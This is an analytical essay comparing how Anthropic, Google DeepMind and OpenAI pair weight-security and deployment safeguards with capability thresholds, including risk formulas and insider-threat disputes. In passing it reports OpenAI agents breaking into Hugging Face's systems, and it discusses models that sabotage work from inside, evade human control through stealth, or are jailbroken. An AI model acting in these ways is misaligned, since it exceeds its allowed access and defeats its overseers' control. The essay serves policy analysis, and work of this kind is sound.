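| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models and locked-down storage | The full set of usual industry safeguards, aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | A target for robustness, based on a safety case; release only after the safeguards demonstrably meet it |
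| 3 | Staff can reach models only from hardened workstations that log their activity | High confidence that nobody can reach the capability at all |
| 4 | Staff generally have no access to the weights, and special hardware shields them | No such level |

The security levels set increasingly strict limits on who could access the weights and from which machine. The deployment levels differed in kind. Level 1 was a set of safeguards, level 2 added a process for proving that they worked, and level 3 was an outcome that Google DeepMind called an open research problem. Level 2 also included a security level among its requirements, so the two sets of levels were not fully separate. The framework described its deployment options as illustrative and had not yet assigned levels to particular capabilities.

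In February 2025, Google DeepMind kept its numbered levels for security, recommending one for each critical capability, but replaced its deployment levels with a procedure. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes this procedure, which applies to any model that reaches a critical level for misuse. The developers build and improve safeguards while writing a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment, that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must review and approve the safety case before the model's general release. After release, the developers keep both the safeguards and the safety case up to date.

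The company said it made the change because every critical capability deserved this thorough process. In effect, something like the old level 2 became the minimum for all of them, so the usual safeguards and occasional red-teaming were no longer enough to meet the framework. However, the revised process has no counterpart to level 3, which was for capabilities so dangerous that nobody outside the company should have access to them.

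Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the procedure and extends it to "tracked" capability levels, a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google now has to assess the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, for models at either tier. Only critical levels require a safety case as well. The assessment can take into account:

- how well the safeguards work in testing
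- how likely misuse is, and how bad it would be
- the size of the release
- the abilities and safeguards of other companies' public models
- the record of past incidents

Version 3.1 gives another reason for preferring a procedure, which is that deployment mitigations are "more iterative and T/CCL-dependent" than security (the abbreviation covers both tiers of capability). Developers keep patching these mitigations as attackers find new jailbreaks, and each one may address only some capabilities, as a classifier for pathogens does nothing about hacking. The difficulty of telling good uses from bad also varies, as the 2024 framework had noted. For example, a question about a software flaw may come from the engineer who has to fix it. Securing the model weights, by contrast, protects every capability at once, and Google says it helps against both misuse and the risks of automated AI research.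 A single set of security levels can therefore cover all of them.

This is a good argument against fixed lists of safeguards but a weaker one against fixed targets. The old level 2 aimed to keep incidents below a number set in advance, and Google could have kept that aim while letting the safeguards vary. Version 3.1 requires only that the added likelihood of harm fall to "an acceptable level", and Google's own governance function decides what is acceptable. The $278 price of a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't show that Google has broken its framework, because the framework contains no figure to compare it with. The framework also lets Google count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk, the kind of comparison that Anthropic warned against in 2023.

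### Who may use the model, and how many

Strict filters are hardest on people with legitimate scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a conventional classifier did. A laboratory developing vaccines would often trigger such filters.

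Anthropic's trusted-user criterion requires the company to decide in advance who may qualify for a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident plan together give equivalent assurance. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge prospective partners on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. The policy makes similar allowances for the company's own staff and for safety testers. Products on general release must pass intensive red-teaming, but for these smaller groups Anthropic relies on controlling access and monitoring how they use the model.

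Under Google's framework, the safeguards a model needs also depend on the size of the release. Small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than public ones, so a safeguard that is too weak for millions of users may be good enough for a few dozen. Google may skip its full capability assessment before giving a model to a handful of trusted testers if its governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google considers background checks and existing access restrictions sufficient protection against its own employees misusing a model's weapons or hacking abilities. Version 1.0 of the framework included automated monitoring of large-scale internal use at deployment level 2.

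A small release is safer because fewer people can try to misuse the model and the developer can examine each user's activity more closely. But exempting some users from safeguards makes their accounts more valuable to attackers than ordinary ones. Anthropic's conditions therefore include secure access as well as vetting, since a weak password on a vetted scientist's account could undo much of the benefit of the background check.

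Weight protection has no close equivalent to these adjustments. A developer can restrict which employees handle the weights, but stolen weights are just as dangerous whether the model has ten users or ten million. The developer also can't vary the protection by subject. Anthropic could relax its biology filters for a vaccine laboratory and keep its filters for other weapons, but a copy of the weights contains all of the model's abilities.

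## How each capability threshold is given its pair of levels

Once a developer has written its security and deployment standards, it has to decide which of them a model must meet. It can sort models into tiers and attach a security standard and a deployment standard to each tier, so that one judgement about the model determines both. Or it can use a table that gives each capability threshold its own security requirement and its own deployment requirement. Anthropic started with tiers in 2023 and moved to a table in October 2024. Google and OpenAI also use tables, but the three companies disagree about some of the entries and have left others blank.

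### One tier or a table of thresholds

In a tier system, a model that meets any one of a tier's conditions is subject to all of that tier's measures. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs of self-replication were enough to require every ASL-3 measure, including those against misuse. Anthropic later explained that it had included the condition to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it concluded that self-replication at this level did not call for ASL-3 and turned the condition into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically change the standard.

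If a company considers half of any tier's requirements pointless for a particular model, it has a reason to change the condition that triggers the tier, and may then lose the useful half as well.

A table separates when protections must rise from which standard must rise and by how much. By May 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next tier by the time it developed models of the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

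A model that crosses several thresholds must meet the requirements for all of them. For security, this means meeting the highest level that any of them requires. Deployment safeguards may each cover only some abilities, so the model needs all the safeguards that apply. A model could also need different levels for deployment and security. If it crossed Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and its higher AI research threshold, it would need ASL-3 safeguards on its product and at least ASL-4 protection for its weights. The 2023 tiers could not represent that combination.

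Tiers do have advantages. Outsiders need to remember only one number per model, and a full package of safeguards offers some protection against dangers nobody thought to list, whereas a table covers only the abilities listed in it. Anthropic partly addressed this gap by promising to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

The table in version 2.2 has two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. Anthropic has since replaced it for future models, but it remains a clear example of decoupling. The numbering is confusing because the number in a threshold's name doesn't always match the number of the standard it requires.

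A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it can give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with such weapons, and it then requires both ASL-3 standards. CBRN-4 concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own experts. Anthropic defined it as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require both ASL-4 standards but had not yet written either.

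AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, requires ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Instead of meeting the deployment standard, Anthropic must write an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals, which are goals the model pursues that its developer did not intend. The case must identify the most immediate risks from these goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. It draws on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and about monitoring and other safeguards. The policy sets seven detailed criteria for misuse but none for the affirmative case.

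AI R&D-5 is the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and Anthropic gave this a number. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in method. If better methods make a model perform as though it had trained with twice the computing power, its effective compute has doubled. Anthropic estimated that three things drove growth between 2018 and early 2024:

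- computing power for training grew about 4.2-fold a year
- more efficient algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold
- better techniques after training were worth a further 3-fold, which was an informal estimate

These multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model crosses the threshold if the company observes or projects two years of such progress within one year, which is 35², or 1,225-fold. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. Squaring magnifies any error in the estimates. If the informal figure were 2 instead of 3, the yearly rate would fall to about 24-fold and the threshold to about 550-fold.

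At AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by states, and thought a higher standard might be necessary. It expected to require another affirmative case, but the table again lists no deployment standard against misuse.

The ability to do AI research also affects security before a model reaches either threshold. The checkpoint that replaced self-replication is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached this checkpoint. It set no such goal for deployment.

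How much AI R&D-4's missing deployment standard matters depends on which threshold a model crosses first. A model past CBRN-3 already needs both ASL-3 standards, so reaching AI R&D-4 adds only the affirmative case. A general-purpose model may cross the two thresholds close together, because its training covers both biology and programming. The missing standard would matter more if Anthropic built a model specialised in programming, with little knowledge of pathogens.

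Hacking had no pair of levels in version 2.2. Anthropic listed it among the abilities that needed further investigation and might one day require ASL-3 security or deployment safeguards. It also thought both might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it was considering tiered access and phased releases.

Anthropic must also apply a threshold's requirements when it cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. A mistake in the table could therefore also impose the wrong requirements on models that lack the ability.

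### Google's numbered security and common procedure

A table in Google's April 2026 framework recommends a security level for each of five critical capabilities. The three that concern misuse all receive level 2+. They cover models that would add to the expected harm, on a severe scale, from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Google describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

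The two thresholds for machine learning research receive higher levels. Google recommends level 3 once its use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Because the level 3 condition describes a speedup that has already happened, Google may judge it partly from records of its own progress. It thinks this is reasonable because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

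Google applies its safety-case procedure for deployment to all five capabilities. The procedure covers only external releases for the misuse capabilities, but for AI research it also covers internal uses that Google considers high-risk. For AI research, the safeguards may include limits on what the model can do, auditing, and training to improve its alignment. Google requires these in addition to measures against large-scale misuse, so unlike Anthropic, it still requires some protection against misuse when a model reaches an AI-research threshold.

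Google's procedure for research also relies less on comparison with other companies' models. Its list of considerations omits them and includes the model's own propensity to behave in misaligned ways.

For Google's lower tier of tracked capabilities, the deployment requirement is more definite than the security requirement, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. One level covers CBRN attacks that would be significant but not severe. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Neither level has a recommended security level, so Google judges whether its existing security is adequate. Both require an assessment of the remaining risk before external release, and the stealth level also requires one before high-risk internal use.

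### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

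The requirements at High differ by category:

- **Biology and chemistry.** OpenAI requires security controls at its High standard, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally.
- **Cybersecurity.** It requires the same two things, and High-standard safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment.
- **Self-improvement.** It requires only the security controls.

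The self-improvement entry applies to a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Reaching this threshold triggers only a security requirement, with no deployment standard or written case about misalignment, so this entry separates security from deployment more completely than any other in the three tables.

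The framework also lists "research categories", which OpenAI still considers too immature to have their own thresholds but which can change what other thresholds require. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm without a person directing them. If a model has this ability and has reached High in any category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. An able research assistant that also works autonomously would therefore need this report as well as secure weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that hacking is otherwise the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

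The table also seems to conflict with the surrounding text. The text requires every model that reaches High to have robust safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before deployment, but the table lists none for self-improvement, which implies that OpenAI could release such a model without special safeguards. The table probably omits them because OpenAI did not expect self-improvement at this level to cause severe harm directly. OpenAI describes High as an earlier milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the security, safety research and operations it will need at Critical.

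OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It uses three tiers each for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The upper two tiers for hacking and for CBRN weapons repeat much of the wording of High and Critical. OpenAI promises to tailor its safety mitigations to the model and the deployment, and describes a single security programme that protects its weights and other critical assets, but it does not list safeguards for each tier.

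This document also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, OpenAI describes in separate chapters how it mitigates systemic risks and how it ensures adequate cybersecurity for its models.

### A model reaches a blank entry

OpenAI's table has almost the same instruction for the Critical level in all three categories, which is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

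On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as of 18 August, the company required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra. Some of Astra's training and testing already met these requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

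It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this was the halt that the table called for. The framework lets OpenAI end a halt by specifying a Critical standard but sets no minimum for that standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare the new safeguards with. OpenAI had also defined several of these safeguards after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the work concerned isolating and monitoring OpenAI's own models during training, and the 2025 table has no entry for that kind of protection at Critical.

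OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to bring training and deployment safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated to 2023. Astra's designation in September still referred to the existing thresholds.

Anthropic's ASL-4 entries had a similar gap. The company had named the standards but not written them, though it had said that ASL-4 security would have to stop state attackers. Google's security entries have less of this problem because they use RAND's scale, which gives Google a published goal for level 4 long before it needs one. No comparable outside scale exists for deployment.

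### The three tables compared

The table below separates deployment requirements that protect against misuse from those that protect against a misaligned model, because the three companies handle misalignment very differently. "None listed" means the company attaches no such requirement to that threshold.

| Threshold | Security of the weights | Protection against misuse | Protection against a misaligned model |
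|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | None listed |
| Anthropic: CBRN-4 | ASL-4 (unwritten) | ASL-4 (unwritten) | None listed |
| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 | None listed | Affirmative case |
| Anthropic: AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 (unwritten) | None listed | Affirmative case expected |
| Google: CBRN, cyber, manipulation | Level 2+ | Safety case for external release | None listed |
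| Google: AI research substantially faster | Level 3 | Safety case for external and high-risk internal use | Covered by the same safety case |
| Google: AI research automated | Level 4 | As above | As above |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | High | High, before external release | Only with long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI: High, cyber | High | High, for external release | High, for large-scale internal use |
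| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | High | None listed | Only with long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI: Critical, all categories | Unwritten; development halts | Unwritten | Unwritten |

Weapons thresholds raise the deployment requirement in all three tables. Anthropic and OpenAI both require strong protection against misuse when a model can help novices make weapons, but neither lists such protection for a model that can do AI research. Google requires a safety case for both capabilities, but for AI research it puts more emphasis on the model's own behaviour and internal use.

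AI-research thresholds raise security requirements, but the pattern is less uniform than for deployment. Only Google clearly demands more security for AI research than for weapons. Anthropic required ASL-3 security at the lower threshold in each area and ASL-4 at the higher one, with possibly something stronger for AI R&D-5. OpenAI applies the same High security standard to all three categories. An AI-research threshold therefore brings at least as much security as a weapons threshold at the same stage, but often less protection against misuse, which is why security looks like the main requirement.

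The entries are also harder to compare across companies than their numbers make it seem, because the companies set their thresholds at different points. Anthropic's AI R&D-5 meant roughly a doubling of the historical speed of progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI progress only doubled in speed, Anthropic's table would have required protection against theft by states, while OpenAI's would have required nothing beyond High unless the model met the other test by being a superhuman research scientist. Google's threshold for level 3 is a "substantial" acceleration, with no figure given. The baselines also differ, so the comparison is rough, but two developers could observe the same speed-up and reach different conclusions about how well to guard their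 weights.

### Exceptions when rivals are less careful

All three companies reserve the right to go below the levels in their tables if a rival has comparable capabilities and weaker protection. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

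OpenAI's conditions are stricter. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in that category only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim

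Google takes rivals' weaker safeguards into account when it assesses a release, and it makes a separate comparison for security. It may accept a security level below its recommendation if the security already in place matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities. This condition is looser than OpenAI's, which requires doing better than the rival. Google also stresses that its recommended levels are for the whole field and would have limited value to society if other developers did not adopt them.

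Comparing security only with security leaves out the effect of rivals' deployment safeguards, which can make strong weight security less useful for the same ability if they are weak. If a rival's public product gives the same dangerous help after an easy jailbreak, a criminal has little reason to steal Google's weights, however well Google guards them. This applies mainly to misuse, because a jailbroken product is a poor substitute for stolen weights if the thief wants to run the model on his own computers and use it to build a better one.

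## When the two levels should differ

A criminal who wants help with a weapon would use different methods to attack a developer than a rival laboratory that wants an automated AI researcher. Most entries in the companies' tables are based on a rule that accounts for this. For each capability, the developer works out who would gain from it, and then which of them could steal the weights.

If a model mainly benefits people who could never break into the developer's systems, the deployment standard matters most, because those people have to use the product. Strong security matters more when the main beneficiaries are organisations with skilled hackers, who can break in and avoid the product.

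Anthropic's current policy applies the rule within a single subject, chemical and biological weapons. For a model that helps people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that individuals and fairly small teams would not become significantly more dangerous, whether they use the product or steal the weights. It expects precautions against opportunistic theft to be enough. A more advanced model might replace the few hundred specialists who can design new weapons. Well-funded teams would gain most from such a model, and Anthropic expects developers to need security roughly at RAND's SL4. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies under the same enforced regime would not have to protect their weights from each other.

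### Google's reasons for each security level

Google's framework is the best illustration of the rule because it gives a short reason for each security level it recommends. For CBRN weapons, Google recommends level 2+. It thinks leaked weights could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build. But it expects the people who gain most to have low to medium resources, and it doubts that they could attempt a theft on the scale of OC3, RAND's category for criminal hacker groups and disgruntled employees. People who need a model's help to grow a pathogen are unlikely to have a team of ten experienced hackers.

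Google's argument is convincing about theft by would-be attackers, but it leaves out the possibility that someone else steals the weights and passes them on. Level 2+ gives some protection against that because its additional measures address insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, who are better able to steal weights than the people Google expects to gain most. Google therefore recommends more security for weapons capabilities than its argument strictly requires.

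The rule alone would suggest a higher level for cyberattacks. A state's hacking unit would gain from a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and it is also among the organisations most able to steal one. Google nevertheless stops at 2+ because it expects that, after a theft, defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt to the new kind of attack.

Defenders have one advantage: they can legally use the developer's product to look for flaws before any theft happens. But someone also has to install the fixes, as the LastPass theft showed. Google does not estimate how long adaptation would take, and a state that attacked within weeks of stealing a model would find many systems not yet updated. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, though its Critical threshold describes a more dangerous model than the one in Google's entry.

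Google recommends level 2+ for manipulation because it thinks the harm would develop more slowly and social defences against large-scale misuse could work. It does not list any such defences, but they might include social networks closing fake accounts and journalists exposing campaigns. These work only after somebody notices the manipulation, and slow harm can be harder to notice. Exposure can also come too late, such as a month after the election a campaign was meant to influence. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, so this is probably its least settled recommendation.

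The organisations that would gain from an automated AI researcher are largely the ones able to steal it. Improving AI models takes a great deal of computing power, so the model would be of little use to a person with a laptop. Those with enough computing power are mainly large companies and states, and some of them are also the most capable thieves. Google is concerned that a thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones and eventually reach the other critical capabilities, including help with weapons and hacking. Google also thinks a thief might run the model without adequate control and oversight.

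Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster. It does not go higher because it expects the extra speed to come from systems of models built into a company's way of working, so a thief who takes the weights alone gets only part of what produced the speed. For a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends level 4 and does not repeat this argument. An attacker with enough computing power might soon use such a model to reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds, and Google warns that this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence. The argument for level 3 would probably have been weaker here anyway, since a model that can do a whole team's job could presumably rebuild much of the software around it.

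### A rough estimate of both routes

Google's reasons bring in two considerations besides the attackers' skill, namely how much damage a theft would do once the world had responded and how much of the ability a thief gets from the weights alone. A simple formula can combine these with the number of attackers:

Risk = the sum, over all attacker groups, of: number of attackers × (chance of getting past the safeguards + chance of stealing the weights × chance of being able to run them) × harm that each successful attacker adds

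The harm counts only what the attacker could not have done without the model. The chance of running the weights is included because a thief also needs suitable hardware and the skill to use it. Adding the chances for the two routes double-counts attackers who succeed at both, but the error is small when the chances are small. With chances of 1% and 10%, for example, the sum is 11% and the exact figure is 10.9%.

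The figures in the following table are invented to show how the comparison works. Harm is in arbitrary units, where 1 is the harm that one successful novice adds in the weapons case.

| | Novices | State teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of stealing the weights | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being able to run them | 0.1 | 1 |
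| Harm added, case A: weapons help | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harm added, case B: automated AI research | 0 | 100 |

In case A, the model helps people make weapons. It adds less harm when a state team uses it than when a novice does, because the state team already has experts. Novices who get past the product's safeguards contribute 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10, and states that do the same add 0.01. Theft by states contributes 5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, and theft by novices contributes almost nothing. In total, use of the product contributes about 10 and theft about 0.1.

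In case B, the model automates AI research. The novices gain nothing because they lack the computing power. The state teams contribute 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5 through the product and 5 × 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 50 through theft.

A developer with a limited budget should prioritize the product's safeguards in case A and security against theft in case B. In case A, making the safeguards ten times harder to get past removes about 9 units of risk, while making theft ten times less likely removes only 0.09. In case B, the same safeguard improvement removes 4.5 units, while the same security improvement removes 45.

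The formula is also a rough guide to how far apart the two standards should be. In case A, the developer could make its product safeguards 100 times better before the two routes became equally dangerous. After that, further work on the product would achieve little, because theft would account for most of the remaining risk. In case B, a tenfold improvement in security would make the routes equally dangerous, at 5 units each. These estimates ignore cost, and a developer might reasonably stop improving security sooner if it is much more expensive than filters.

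The formula also treats attackers as independent. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, because one person who posts a universal jailbreak can enable many novices to succeed at once. The average could still be 10, but it would come from long periods with few successful attackers and occasional days with hundreds. A developer that sees few successful attacks for a year has therefore learned less about the average than it might think.

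### What changes if the thief publishes the weights

The calculation so far assumes that only the thief uses the stolen model. Suppose instead that stolen weights have a 5% chance of becoming public. If five state teams each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, so the chance of theft followed by publication is 0.41 × 0.05, or about 2%. Publication would give the 10% of novices who can run the model access to it without safeguards. They would add 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 units of harm, so the possibility of publication adds about 2 units to the risk in case A.

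That is about 20 times the harm the states would do with the weights themselves. Use of the product is still the larger risk, at 10 compared with roughly 2.1 for theft, but the developer can now improve its filters only about fivefold before theft becomes the larger risk. If it has already improved them tenfold, use of the product contributes 1, and another tenfold improvement would remove only 0.9. Cutting each state's chance of theft from 10% to 5% would remove slightly more. The deployment standard for weapons help can therefore reasonably be ahead of the security standard, but only by a limited amount. A developer that keeps improving its filters will at some point have to guard its weights against attackers who gain little from the capability themselves.

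The 5% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.5%, publication would add only about 0.2, and the two standards could be much further apart. A state that has worked hard to steal a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, including not wanting terrorists to have it. But a politically motivated hacker might publish the weights as a protest, a criminal group might sell copies, and any thief might have the files stolen in turn.

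When the risk is that a model could help people build weapons, a security standard should keep out the thieves most likely to spread the weights, even if they are less skilled than states. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers such thieves but not states that specifically target Anthropic, which is sensible if states seldom share what they steal.

In case B, publication would mainly help companies and states that have the computing power for AI research but lack the skill to steal a model. It would add to a risk that already comes mostly from theft, so it would strengthen the case for security but would not change which standard comes first.

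### Anthropic's May 2025 change to ASL-3 security

In May 2025, Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning to its own staff. Until then, its ASL-3 Security Standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to every insider working for a foreign state and to "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after the change took effect, the company announced its ASL-3 protections, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under them.

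On weapons, Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people a model without working safeguards. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, it argued that the threats generally do not depend on theft because they involve AI systems sabotaging the company's work from the inside.

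The formula supports the part about weapons if the number of insiders is small. If 100 employees have this kind of access and each has a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With a 5% chance of publication and 100 novices able to run the model, the insiders add about 0.5 to the risk in case A, compared with 10 from use of the product.

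Anthropic's critics doubted that the number was small. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, published the main criticism the day after Anthropic announced its protections. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights, or how many employees could get access to one. He thought a high fraction of employees might have access if the phrase covers every way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

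He also argued that a company cannot easily exclude insiders from its security standard and still keep out the criminals the standard does cover. Criminals often hack an employee's account and use that person's access, so a system that one employee could steal from alone is also open to anyone who takes over the account. This seems to be his strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on how honest Anthropic's staff are. Anthropic's two-person rule would block some of these attacks, but the standard no longer required the company to protect against the employee whose account the hackers had taken.

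Greenblatt also argued that one of the easiest ways for employees to assess their company's security is to consider how they would steal the weights themselves. If the company no longer promises to prevent theft by employees, they may find it harder to tell whether it is meeting its standard, or to complain if it isn't.

On weapons, he was "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that security is less important at this level. But he warned that as models became more valuable, people might steal them for other reasons, and the weights might then spread widely. This is the publication route from the previous example, starting with a thief who has no interest in weapons.

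Greenblatt disagreed with Anthropic mainly over AI research. The policy required only ASL-3 security for models from the AI R&D-4 threshold up to AI R&D-5, where it required at least ASL-4. Greenblatt guessed that a model just past the lower threshold would speed up AI research about 1.5-fold, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until the speedup was something like fivefold. Careless or hostile developers could use a stolen model to speed up their own research. He suggested requiring ASL-4 security from AI R&D-4 onward.

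The formula favours Greenblatt here. Even if a stolen entry-level researcher does only a tenth of the harm assumed in case B, theft by the five state teams still contributes 5, compared with 0.5 from use of the product. Anthropic was probably right that sabotage by the model was a serious danger at this threshold, but that does not make theft less harmful. Google also treats theft as a major concern at roughly this stage. Google's reservation about ways of working somewhat supports Anthropic's position, since a rival that stole an entry-level researcher would have to build its own system around it.

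The timing of the change also made Greenblatt suspicious. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If its security met the new definition but not the old one, Anthropic might have briefly broken its own policy. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old definition but cost too much to keep up. Anthropic reported that it had begun preparing the protections before any of its models required them, which fits with careful planning but doesn't explain why the definition changed so late. Greenblatt did not consider the immediate danger large, and he noted that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

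### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI models of their own. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy because the ASL-3 standard explicitly covers corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, its members could get physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, but he objected that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams without making an exception for those with the best access.

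Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky argued that the attack Habryka described was outside the scope of the policy after the May change, because he read "insiders" as including people at partner companies with authorised access. He also explained the reasoning behind the standard more plainly than the policy does. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough.

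Habryka thought this was a reasonable judgement about risk but not a reasonable reading of the policy. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be around 50 to 100 people, but Karnofsky's reading seemed to him to include 2,000 to 3,000. In the earlier estimate, 100 insiders added about 0.5 to the risk in case A. With 2,500 insiders and the same chances per person, the probability that at least one steals the model is about 92%, and the added risk rises to about 4.6, nearly half of what product use adds. Most people at a cloud company would be much less likely to succeed than an Anthropic engineer, so the real effect would be smaller. Even so, Anthropic's claim that few employees could steal a model depends on who counts as an insider.

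Karnofsky disputed the larger number. He had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not think thousands of partner staff had it. He thought the standard still covered partner staff who could reach the machines but lacked this authorisation, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to prevent any of its own staff from reading customers' data. An outside security firm had examined and endorsed the system. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. An outsider cannot settle this from public information. Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

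Habryka also questioned whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He reasoned that companies would have less reason to race if rivals could steal a model as soon as its developer had spent $100 billion training it, and that governments worried about a secretive laboratory could inspect a stolen copy. In case B, this would mean that the harm from some thefts might be much lower than 100, or even negative. That is possible if the thief is cautious and mainly wants to inspect the model. But it is a poor reason to leave the weights exposed, because a developer that lets in cautious thieves can't keep out the others, and a race in which every participant holds the leader's model might be faster.

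In 2026, Anthropic again considered the threat from the most trusted insiders, for the kind of capability where Greenblatt had thought them most important. It now recommends that any developer whose AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields should show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft. Together, these recommendations fit the rule better than the single ASL-3 standard did, because that standard had to cover both capabilities.

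### Patching a jailbreak and recalling a stolen copy

The estimates above count bypassing the safeguards and stealing the weights as equal successes for an attacker, although only theft gives permanent access.

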